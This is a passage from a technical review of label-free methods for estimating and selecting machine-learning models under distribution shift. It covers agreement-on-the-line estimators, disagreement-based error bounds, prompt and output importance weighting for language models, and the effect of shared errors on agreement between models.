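Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. On both datasets, calibration deteriorated as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Yet error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between error and disagreement levelled off. The calibration measures do not explain this pattern, so disagreement may be more useful than the theory can justify.

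The greatest danger for selection is a candidate whose copies all make the same mistakes. Model C relies on a hospital marking, and its copies probably would too. They would then agree with one another on the target scans, so C's error would appear low.

### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement between different candidates and did not assume that it equals accuracy. For two models f and g, they define

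Agr(f, g) = the share of inputs on which f(x) = g(x).

They computed this for pairs of neural networks on source and target inputs, applied the probit transform, and plotted target agreement against source agreement. They report three regularities:

1. When source and target accuracy lie close to a line, source and target agreement do too.
2. In these cases, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
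3. When accuracy does not lie close to a line, agreement doesn't either.

The table gives the fitted lines on the probit scale. The fits use 50 networks for the ImageNet photographs and at least 150 for each of the other shifts.

| Target data | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: intercept | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope | Agreement: intercept | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, re-collected | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
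| CIFAR-10.2, re-collected | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2, re-collected | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10C, fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10C, snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
| fMoW, satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17, tumour slides | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |
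| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |

For the first six shifts, Baek and colleagues repeatedly fitted both lines to ten random models to test whether the two slopes differ. Only CIFAR-10.2 showed a significant difference.

The match between the accuracy and agreement lines seems to be specific to neural networks. On the fog images, random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods followed the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement lines had different slopes and intercepts from that line. Jiang and colleagues' calibration theory does not explain the match, because it covers repeated runs of one training procedure and these pairs include networks of different designs. Baek and colleagues leave the cause open.

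### From the agreement line to an accuracy estimate

Their simpler algorithm, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Compute the agreement of every pair of candidates on the source validation inputs and on the target inputs.
2. Convert these numbers to probits and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Estimate each candidate's target accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(Acc_s) + b).

Suppose a network has 95% source accuracy and the target is the fog images. The probit of 0.95 is 1.645, so the agreement line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which converts back to an estimated target accuracy of 88.3%. The accuracy line, which a user could not draw without target labels, gives 0.834 × 1.645 − 0.228 = 1.144, or 87.4%, so the estimate is about one point too high. On CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes differ more, the estimate for the same network would be 87.6%, compared with 83.6% from the accuracy line.

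A second algorithm, ALine-D, also uses each candidate's own agreement with the others. Let z_i be the probit of candidate i's source accuracy and w_i the unknown probit of its target accuracy. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, every pair of candidates satisfies

(w_i + w_j)/2 = Φ⁻¹(Agr_t(i, j)) + a × [(z_i + z_j)/2 − Φ⁻¹(Agr_s(i, j))].

Once the slope has been fitted, every term on the right-hand side is known. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 such equations, which ALine-D solves for w by least squares. It needs at least three candidates.

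Baek and colleagues compared both algorithms with earlier methods. These are average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points. "Plain agreement" uses agreement itself as the estimate of accuracy.

| Target data | ALine-S | ALine-D | Plain agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 5.98 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 5.42 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 6.70 | 1.14 |
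| CIFAR-10C, fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 3.47 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10C, snow | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.57 | 1.31 |
| fMoW | 1.44 | 1.30 | 8.99 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 6.79 | 11.93 |
| iWildCam | 6.01 | 4.95 | 7.35 | 12.12 |

Where the lines are straight, ALine-D and thresholding are often about equally accurate on average. Thresholding did worse on networks with low target accuracy, while ALine-D worked about as well on those as on better networks. Plain agreement was much less accurate, so the line adds a lot of information.

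The candidates can all be checkpoints from a single training run. When Baek and colleagues tested ALine-D this way, its average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### Failures on Camelyon17 and iWildCam

On the tumour slides, the two lines are nearly the same, but neither fits the models well. The accuracy line explains only 26% of the variation in target accuracy on the probit scale. The agreement line has a similarly low R² of 0.23, which a user can calculate without labels and correctly take as a reason not to trust source accuracy here.

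On the wildlife photographs, the agreement line and the accuracy line differ. For a network with 75% source accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 57%, while the accuracy line gives 67%. ALine-D's estimates were off by 5.0 points on average, and those from average confidence were off by 4.5.

The wildlife photographs are also a borderline case. Miller and colleagues count them among the shifts with a linear trend because they fitted pretrained networks (R² of 0.88) separately from those trained from scratch (R² of 0.54). Baek and colleagues fitted a single line, with an R² of 0.74, and count the dataset as a failure. Agreement between models was a sign of trouble here too, but a user with only pretrained candidates might have done well with source validation.

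### One rising line keeps the source ranking

ALine-S applies the same a and b to every candidate. If a is positive, a candidate with higher source accuracy gets a higher estimate, so the method picks the same model as source validation. With the fog line, models A and B from the two-model example, which score 88% and 87% on the source, would get estimates of 78.3% and 77.1%.

Baek and colleagues therefore recommend a different use of agreement in model selection, as a test of whether to trust source validation. The user checks whether the agreements lie on a line and, if they do, picks the candidate with the highest source accuracy. If they do not, ALine-S does not provide a better ranking.

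Extending the two-model example to four candidates shows how the check can work. Suppose two candidates have A's accuracies and two have B's. Each item has two possible answers, and the candidates' errors are independent within the easy items and within the hard ones.

| Pair of candidates | Agreement on source | Agreement on target |
|---|---|---|
| Two like A | 83% | 60% |
| One like A, one like B | 80% | 61% |
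| Two like B | 78% | 66% |

The pairs of models that agree most on the source agree least on the target, so the fitted line slopes downwards. This is a strong sign that the source ranking will not hold on the target.

But the warning depends on independent errors. If the two models like A made nearly identical mistakes, they would agree on almost everything on both distributions, the line would slope upwards, and the warning would disappear. The impossibility argument from the first section applies here too, because agreement rates don't depend on labels. A good fit is therefore evidence for the source ranking, but it can't prove that the ranking holds.

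### Whether the pairwise version can reorder candidates

ALine-D can change the order, because it treats each candidate separately. Let r_ij be the amount by which the target agreement of candidates i and j, as a probit, lies above the fitted line. Solving the least-squares problem gives

w_i = a z_i + b + [2(n − 1)/(n − 2)] × r̄_i,

where r̄_i is the average of r_ij over the other candidates. The first two terms are the ALine-S estimate. The last term raises a candidate that agrees with the others on the target more than the line predicts, and lowers one that agrees with them less. If all the agreements lie exactly on the line, the last term is zero and the source ranking returns.

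Small deviations can reverse a small lead. With ten candidates and a slope of 0.8, A's one-point lead over B on the source corresponds to 0.039 on the probit scale, and the factor in square brackets is 2.25. B therefore overtakes A if its average deviation is more than 0.017 higher than A's, which is about half a percentage point when target agreement is near 80%.

ALine-D favours candidates that agree with the majority on the target, which helps only when the majority is right. If most of the other candidates are right about the hard items, the correction favours B, because B agrees with them more often than A does, but if most of them share A's mistakes, it favours A.

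The published experiments don't show how often this improves selection. On Camelyon17, ALine-D had an estimation error of 5.5 points, compared with 8.3 for ALine-S, so the correction contains information about individual models. But Baek and colleagues did not report selection regret. They reported a rank correlation of 0.995 between ALine-D's estimates and true accuracy for a single network across many kinds of image corruption. This shows that ALine-D can rank corruptions by how much they reduce that network's accuracy, but doesn't test whether it can rank different networks.

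### Worst-case disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used disagreement to put an upper limit on a candidate's target error. Let D_s(f, g) and D_t(f, g) be the shares of source and target inputs on which f and g disagree. If y* gives the true label of every input, a model's error is its disagreement with y*, so

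target error of f = source error of f + [D_t(f, y*) − D_s(f, y*)].

The user cannot compute the bracket without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic g, a second classifier trained to agree with f on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. If the bracket is at least as large for the critic as for the true labels, then

target error of f ≤ source error of f + D_t(f, g) − D_s(f, g),

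apart from a margin for sampling error.

For example, model A has a source error of 12%. If its critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 36% of target inputs, its target error is at most 12 + (36 − 2) = 46%. Its true target error is 33%. Model B has a source error of 13%. If B's critic disagrees with B on 2% of source inputs and 27% of target inputs, B's limit is 13 + (27 − 2) = 38%, and its true target error is 22%. A cautious user would choose B because its limit is lower. Unlike ALine-S, this method can reverse the source ranking, because each candidate has its own critic.

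The limits may not rank the models in the same order as their true errors, since some limits are looser than others. The condition on the critic can also fail, and the user cannot check it without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg build the critic as a linear classifier on the candidate's own features. If model C's features record little besides the hospital marking, the critic has few ways to disagree with model C. The limit could then be too low for the candidate that the user most needs to rule out.

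### Agreement between whole sets of probabilities

Ordinary agreement uses only each model's top answer. If two models give a tumour probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they count as disagreeing, although they are almost equally unsure. If they give 0.95 and 0.55, they count as agreeing. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, instead compared the full sets of class probabilities, using measures such as the Hellinger distance:

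H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p_k q_k)).

This measure is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities and 1 when no class has nonzero probability under both. It is about 0.01 and 0.36 in the two cases above, so it ranks their disagreement in the opposite order from top-answer agreement. Schirmer and colleagues report that such measures gave better estimates of target error than top-answer agreement did. However, these measures depend on the models' probabilities as well as their answers, so a shift that distorts confidence can also distort the measured disagreement.

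## Reweighting and bootstrapping when the output is text

Once a radiologist has labeled 1,000 scans, the labels can be used to test any number of classifiers, because each label describes the scan. A grade for free text, such as "7 out of 10", applies only to that text, so comparing six language models on 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 grades. If the models sample their tokens at random, running them again produces new texts that need new grades.

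A reference answer belongs to the prompt, so the same one can serve every candidate. But a scorer (a person, a program, a similarity metric or another model) must still compare each candidate's text with it.

For graded text, the covariate-shift assumption also requires the scorer to give the same text for the same prompt the same average grade in source and target, which may not hold. For example, a scorer might pass 90% of good texts in both, but pass 10% of bad texts on the source and 40% on the target, where errors are harder to spot. A candidate that writes good texts 60% of the time would then pass 58% of the time on the source and 70% on the target, while one that writes good texts 50% of the time would pass 50% and 65% of the time. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 5. The better candidate still ranks first in this example, but the order can change if the scorer becomes lenient only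 towards the kind of error that one candidate makes.

The target score of a language model is an average over two distributions, one of prompts and one of texts:

target score = E over target prompts x of {E over texts t from the model of [s(x, t)]},

where s(x, t) is the grade of text t for prompt x. Weighting can correct either distribution. Weighting prompts lets a user carry a candidate's grades from source prompts to target prompts. Weighting outputs lets a user apply the grades of one model's texts to another model.

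### Weighting prompts through embeddings

To weight prompts, one runs every candidate model on the source prompts, grades the outputs and multiplies each grade by the prompt's importance weight. The weight depends only on the prompt, so all candidates share it. However, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes estimating a density ratio directly from text as infeasible, because prompts are long sequences of tokens that depend on one another.

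They therefore use an embedding model, which turns each prompt into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They train a classifier to tell source embeddings from target embeddings and convert its probabilities to weights, as with ordinary inputs.

Embeddings are still long, typically 384 to 1,024 numbers, so small shifts add up. If 384 independent, normally distributed features each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the mean squared weight is e^3.84, or about 47, and a thousand graded prompts have an effective sample size of about 21. Real embedding features are correlated, so the loss in effective sample size may be smaller.

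Lin, Li and colleagues applied the weights to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, the basic version has three steps:

1. On each labelled source question, compute one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these values do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size.
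3. For a new question, return every answer for which one minus its probability is at or below the threshold.

After a shift, the set may contain the right answer less than 90% of the time. The weighted version gives more weight to source questions that resemble the target questions. It also adds one imaginary question with an infinite value and a weight equal to the largest real weight, which makes the sets larger when a few questions carry most of the weight.

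The imaginary question's share of the total weight is between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. At the 90% level, a share above 10% makes the threshold infinite, so the method must return every possible answer. This guarantees coverage but gives no information, and it always happens when n_eff is below nine.

The test used exam-style questions from the MMLU collection, with six options each. The researchers calibrated 16 open models on one of 17 subjects and tested them on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. Without weights, median coverage was below 90% for several models. Weighting raised the median for every model and made very low coverage less common, but it also made the sets somewhat larger. Results were similar across three embedding models and three source-or-target classifiers.

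This is good evidence that prompt embeddings contain useful information about a shift. But coverage cannot be used to rank models, because a poor model can reach 90% by returning larger sets. The experiment also relied on a fixed list of answers, and Lin, Li and colleagues note that open-ended generation would need new score functions and evaluation protocols.

### Variables that the embedding leaves out

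An embedding discards part of the text, and some causes of a shift are not in the text at all. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give the characteristics of the people who wrote or labelled the texts as an example. If such a variable affects both the loss and the chance that a prompt comes from the target, weights based on the embedding give a biased estimate. With large samples, the bias is at most

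ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The data provide two of these quantities, and the user must assume the other three:

- ν² is the mean squared weight, which is high when the source covers the target poorly.
- σ² is the mean squared error of a model that predicts the loss from the embedding.
- C_Y² is the share of that error that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase the mean squared weight.
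- ρ measures how strongly the omitted variables' effects on the loss and on the weights go together.

Suppose the estimated error rate is 20%, σ is 0.4, ν is 1.5 and the user assumes that ρ × C_Y × C_D is 0.2. The bias is then at most 12 points, so the error rate could be as high as 32%. Under the same assumption, a second candidate with an estimated error rate of 22% and a σ of 0.3 could have an error rate of at most 31%. A cautious user would choose the second candidate, although its estimated error rate is higher.

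A user can find a plausible value for the assumed product by hiding some known features and measuring how much they would have mattered. The right value varies a lot between datasets. When Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael trained models to minimise the upper limit, target performance peaked at a product of about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.06 on another.

They also estimated how well GPT-4.1 would solve altered mathematics problems, using its results on the original MATH collection. One target set had changes to surface details such as the numbers, and the other had changes to the logic of the problems. They combined weights with a model that predicts the loss, much as Ulichney and Coston did. The estimates were too optimistic for both sets, and more so when the logic had changed.

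Several of the text representations tested did not capture the change in the problems with changed logic. Their weights were therefore nearly equal, with a mean squared weight near 1, which made the effective sample size misleadingly close to the actual one. GPT-4.1's own representation captured the change and gave a much larger mean squared weight. One word-list method gave a large negative estimate of the mean squared weight, which is impossible for an average of squares and can indicate that the source does not cover the target.

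Unknown training data may be part of the explanation. Weighting compares the target prompts with the validation prompts, so it does not require the training data. But if a model saw the validation problems during training, its score on them partly reflects memorisation. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH but not the altered problems. An altered problem can have almost the same embedding as the original and still be much harder for a model that memorised the original. Weighting cannot remove the effect of memorisation, so if only some candidates memorised the validation set, the weighted scores will favour those candidates.

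### How much real prompts change

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured shifts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided English prompts by month, by user group and by region, and formed 192 pairs of source and target sets. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 source sets, which gave 81 models.

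For each pair, they compared a model trained on source prompts with one trained on prompts from the target's own group. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better response. They measured how similar the prompts were with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is near 1 for similar collections of text and near 0 for very different ones.

| Difference between source and target | MAUVE | Source-trained model lost | Source-trained model won |
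|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random splits of the same prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so all three shifts were substantial. The loss rate, which is the share of comparisons lost to a model trained on target-like data, averages 73% across the three rows. It does not measure the drop in accuracy.

The size of the shift did not determine the loss rate. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more similar than prompts from different periods, but the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. This may be because both models in a comparison over time could learn from the earlier months, while the models in the other comparisons learned from different groups or regions.

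The regional figures suggest that prompt weighting could fail across regions, because few source prompts would resemble the target ones. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, so weighting could give more influence to early prompts with those features. Seegmiller and Preum did not test weighting or model selection, so their results show that the problem is common but not how well weighting would solve it.

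### Weighting one model's texts to evaluate another

Suppose a scorer has graded 1,000 texts by model A, and a team wants to evaluate model B on the same prompts without grading B's texts. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) studies this problem using human rankings of one model's responses. The basic solution is to give more weight to texts that B is more likely to write:

E over texts from A of [P_B(t | x) / P_A(t | x) × s(x, t)] = E over texts from B of [s(x, t)].

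The equation holds if A can produce every text that B can. Using it requires the probabilities of A's texts under both models, and the provider of a commercial model may not release these probabilities.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the weight is a product of token ratios. Suppose A gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 50%, and B gives them 55% and 45%. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and their mean square under A is (1.21 + 0.81) / 2 = 1.01. If every token has these probabilities and the ratios are independent, the mean squared weight of a 500-token text is 1.01^500, or about 145. About 145 graded texts by A then give about as much information as one graded text by B.

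The next table gives the effective sample size of 1,000 graded texts. The mean squared ratio is 1.10 when B gives the two tokens probabilities of about 66% and 34%.

| Length of text | Mean squared ratio 1.01 | Mean squared ratio 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 905 | 386 |
| 50 tokens | 608 | 9 |
| 200 tokens | 137 | Less than 1 |
| 500 tokens | 7 | Less than 1 |

The values below 1 come from using true averages in the formula. The effective size of an actual sample is at least 1, and in these cases a single text determines nearly the whole result.

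Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive the general formula behind this calculation in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. They study reinforcement learning in which a language model learns from graded texts that an older copy of itself wrote. *VESPO* (2026), which covers the same kind of training, describes simple weighting of whole texts as impractical because the variance grows exponentially with length.

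The weights can degenerate even between two versions of the same model. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on texts generated by copies of it up to ten training steps old. The effective sample size collapsed, and accuracy then dropped sharply. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training run in which the effective sample size for single tokens fell below half the actual number, which means the mean squared token ratio was above 2. If the ratios were independent, a ten-token text would have a mean squared weight above 1,000. These are training experiments, but two separately developed candidates may differ far more than two copies of one model.

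Several proposed methods reduce the variance but do not solve the selection problem. One caps the weights, which introduces bias, as it does with ordinary inputs. Another replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. If B is 20 times as likely as A to write a 500-token text, the text's weight falls from 20 to 20^(1/500), or about 1.006. Nearly all texts then have almost equal weight, so every candidate gets an estimate close to A's average score.

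Zhang and colleagues multiply the ratios only up to the current token. This is exact when the training signal depends only on the text so far, because the later ratios average 1 and only add noise. A grade for a finished text depends on all its tokens, so leaving out the later ratios would bias the estimate.

Grades from everyday use can also be biased if users choose their own model. For example, experts may prefer model A and grade more strictly, which would lower A's average grade even if its texts were better. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine usage records with a small experiment that assigns models at random and with new outputs from the candidates on stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and the new outputs are enough to identify each model's value, while the usage records only reduce the estimation error. In tests on summarization and coding,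 none of the six families of estimators was best under all conditions. The approach avoids much of the grading but still needs some grades from the randomized experiment.

### Why the parametric bootstrap stalls

For free text, the parametric bootstrap would simulate reference answers as labels, so the fitted model would have to generate good answers to target prompts.

A model that reliably did this would often be the best one to deploy, so the team would have little need to choose among the others. An exception is a model that is too slow or expensive for everyday use but can write references for smaller candidates. Even then, someone must check that its answers to the target prompts are good, and a scorer must compare the candidates' texts with those answers.

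The bootstrap also refits each candidate many times on simulated training data. Seegmiller and Preum estimate that their study took 1,200 hours on one graphics processor, or about 15 hours for each of the 81 fine-tuned models, including response generation and shift measurement. At that rate, the 2,400 refits in the earlier example with six candidates would take about four years on one processor. Repeating the original training as well as the fine-tuning would take far more computing time, and users of a commercial model usually can't repeat the original training at all.

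The choice of model to write the references can also decide the result. If each candidate writes its own references, its score measures how well it agrees with itself. Suppose one candidate always gives the same wrong answer to a prompt, and another chooses at random among ten equally good phrasings. With exact matching, the first candidate agrees with its own reference every time and the second only 10% of the time. A more flexible scorer would treat the ten phrasings as equivalent, but the first candidate would still get a perfect score for its wrong answer. Using one outside model for all references avoids direct self-grading, but it favours candidates that share that model's style or mistakes.

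### Where parts of both methods still work

Some language-model tasks have short answers that a program can check. If the correct answer to a sum is 17, that label depends only on the prompt, so the team can use it to grade every candidate, however long the explanation before the answer. The team can run each new candidate on the labelled source prompts and weight the result for each prompt, without having to weight the outputs. The assumptions about prompts still matter, as the overoptimistic estimates for GPT-4.1 on the altered mathematics problems show.

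Known categories of prompt can be used instead of an embedding that has hundreds of features. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the target contains the same categories as the source, but in unknown proportions. One of their methods estimates those proportions by training a classifier to recognise the categories and averaging its probabilities over the target inputs. The classifier can be wrong about individual inputs as long as the average is accurate for each possible mixture.

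In the two-model example, suppose easy and hard items are two categories of prompt, and a classifier misclassifies 10% of the prompts in each. It would estimate the target shares as 26% easy and 74% hard, while the true shares are 20% and 80%. The estimated scores would be about 69% for A and 79% for B, so B would still rank first.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version without category labels, which weights source examples by the similarity of their embeddings to each target prompt. They mixed general-knowledge questions with school mathematics problems in 100 different proportions, and set a threshold for flagging wrong answers from a language model. The share of wrong answers caught varied less across the mixtures with weights than without them. The test supports prompt weighting more than model selection, because it set a threshold for only one model and used short answers that GPT-4o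 checked against known solutions.

One can also fit a parametric model to the scores instead of the texts. Suppose a scorer has graded A and B on the same number of source prompts, 100 easy and 100 hard for each model, and the pass rates equal the accuracies in the two-model example. With the true target shares, the estimated scores are again 67% for A and 78% for B. To measure the uncertainty, one can simulate 100 new pass-or-fail grades per category from each model's pass rates, recompute the two target scores and repeat this many times. If the grades are independent, B stays ahead in about 98% of the simulations. This requires no new texts or retraining, so it also works for finished commercial models.

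The 98% accounts for chance in the source grades, but not for a change in the pass rates within each category, a change in the scorer or an error in the estimated shares. If prompts are represented by embeddings instead of categories, a regression can predict each candidate's score from the prompt. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael used a predictor of this kind in their estimates for GPT-4.1, but the estimates were still too optimistic.

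## Agreement between language models on generated text

Measuring agreement requires only the outputs of several models on the same inputs. It needs no importance weights or refitting, and it works with commercial models that return only text. But it is harder to decide when two free-text outputs agree, and their agreement is weaker evidence of their quality.

### Fine-tuned copies that agree too much

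Researchers first observed the agreement line in networks they had mostly trained from scratch. Teams that use language models more often fine-tune one large pretrained model, which means training it a little further on their own task. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model differ much less than two networks trained from scratch.

This is a problem because the method infers the fall in accuracy from the fall in agreement. Suppose two copies are each right on 80% of source inputs and 65% of target inputs. They could agree on 85% of source inputs and still agree on 83% of target inputs if both give the answer the pretrained model would have given when an input is unfamiliar. The method would then estimate that accuracy has barely changed, when it has dropped by 15 points.

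In 2024, Saxena, Kim and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared three ways of making the copies differ:

- starting the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer, from different random numbers
- presenting the training examples in a different order
- training each copy on a different random tenth of the data.

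The experiments tested image models built on CLIP and two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. The language tasks were classifying sentence pairs and answering questions by marking the relevant words in a passage. For question answering, the source data came from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia articles, and the target data included Amazon reviews and Reddit posts.

An answer to such a question can be partly right, so they scored it by F1, which is twice the number of words it shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. For example, "Spring 1912" and "in spring 1912" share two words and have five in total, so their F1 is 0.8. They measured agreement by computing F1 with one model's answer as the reference for the other's, so the agreement line doesn't require exact matches.

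Only random last layers reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two methods, agreement fell much less than accuracy. The table gives the average error of ALine-D, the pairwise version of the method, as a percentage of the true score. For example, an estimate of 66 for a true score of 60 has an error of 10%.

| What differed between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | SNLI sentence pairs |
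|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

In one exception, Saxena and colleagues trained only the last layer of GPT2-Medium on sentence pairs, and random subsets gave a slightly lower error (5.3%) than random last layers (5.9%).

Another way to get variety is to fine-tune different base models. Eleven language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families fell close to one accuracy line after fine-tuning, and agreement between them followed nearly the same line. With several base models and random last layers, ALine-D's error on four question-answering shifts ranged from 1.6% to 6.3%. Thresholded confidence's error ranged from 4.0% to 24.4%, although it was slightly better than ALine-D on one shift, a set of newer Wikipedia articles.

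These are errors in estimated scores, and the study did not report selection regret. If all candidates lie near one rising line, the candidate with the best source validation score is already a good choice, and agreement is mainly useful for checking that the line exists.

### From marked answers to written ones

Saxena and colleagues also had GPT-2 write its answers token by token instead of marking words in the passage. All three kinds of randomness then produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line, and the errors of ALine-S, the simpler version, ranged from 4.9% to 16.4%. The researchers suggest that choosing among all possible tokens at each step creates enough variety by itself. They found similar lines when they fine-tuned several GPT and OPT models in this way.

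This shows that the method can work on generated text, but the answers were short and each question had a reference answer. The models had also all been trained on the source task, while a user choosing among finished language models often has candidates that were not. When checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, answered the questions without fine-tuning, R² was 0.91 for the accuracy line and 0.89 for the agreement line. Both are below the 0.95 that the researchers required before relying on an agreement line, and they report that the method did not reliably predict such models' performance. The weak agreement fit was at least a sign that the source scores were a less reliable guide. The researchers left long-form text for future work.

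### When two good texts do not match

Suppose a question has one correct answer with 50 equally likely wordings. If two perfect models choose their wordings independently, the chance of an exact match is

50 × (1/50)² = 1/50 = 2%.

As with references that candidates write for themselves, exact matching favours a fixed wording, even a wrong one.

One remedy is to measure how similar the texts are. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) uses this to decide when a small model's answer is good enough. Several small models answer the same prompt, and each answer's score is its average similarity to the others. The system returns the highest-scoring answer if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the prompt to a model with 70 billion parameters. The similarity measures range from counts of shared words to distances between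 embeddings.

They compared this with a system that used the probabilities a model gave to its own tokens. The table shows each system's score out of 100 when it could use 40% of the large model's computation. For both systems, the scores come from the combination of models that did best on the task.

| Task | Agreement between small models | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
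| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 84.3 | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| News summaries | 26.1 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| French–English translation | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 75.0 | 77.6 | 80.7 |

The gain was clear on SQuAD and very small on summaries and translation. On trivia questions, agreement did worse than token probabilities, possibly because small models that lack a fact tend to make the same popular guess. Soiffer and colleagues chose between answers to a single prompt, so their results show that agreement in meaning is some evidence of an answer's quality, but not that it can rank models.

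### Why grouping by meaning is only a partial repair

A stricter approach groups the texts by meaning and counts two models as agreeing if their texts are in the same group. In the example with 50 wordings, all the correct texts form one group, so two perfect models agree 100% of the time. Grouping repeated samples from one model in the same way measures that model's confidence, which the next section covers.

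This works because only one meaning is right. If someone asks for a name for a bakery and ten names are equally good, two perfect models that choose independently at random agree 10% of the time, even with perfect grouping. Two duller models that always propose the most obvious name agree every time, so selecting by agreement would favour them. Two good letters of advice or holiday plans can likewise recommend different things.

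Measuring similarity of meaning is also difficult. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

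Embeddings also make candidates hard to tell apart, because most of the similarity between their responses comes from the shared prompt. Across 18 language models, Qiu and colleagues measured an average embedding distance between two responses to the same prompt of 0.101 when they came from the same model and 0.176 when they came from different models. The average was 0.895 for responses drawn at random from all prompts and models. Differences in quality between models must therefore show up within a narrow range of small distances, along with differences in emphasis and style that may be unrelated to quality.

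### How shared errors change agreement

Even when each question has one right answer, agreement depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Let a and b be the accuracies of two models on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and the wrong options are equally likely, then

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3.

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, agreement is 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58, or 58%.

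Now suppose the errors overlap as much as possible. The better model is wrong on 20% of questions, and the other model gives the same wrong answers to those and is also wrong on another 10%. They agree on the 70% of questions that both get right and the 20% that both get wrong, so they agree on 90% in total. Agreement is 32 points higher than before, although neither model's accuracy has changed.

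Agreement would be a good basis for selection if the models' errors were independent. The formula increases with a whenever b is above 25%, so a more accurate candidate would agree more often with any third model that does better than guessing. Shared errors can give less accurate candidates the higher average agreement. Suppose candidate P has 80% accuracy, Q and R have 70% each, and P's errors are independent of theirs. P then agrees with each of them on 58% of questions. If Q and R also had independent errors, they would agree on 52%, and P would have the highest average agreement. If they agree on more than 58%, both have a higher average than P, and a user who chooses either loses 10 points of accuracy. This takes just over six points of extra agreement, which could arise if Q and R come from the same developer or learned from similar data.

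### Measurements of correlated failure

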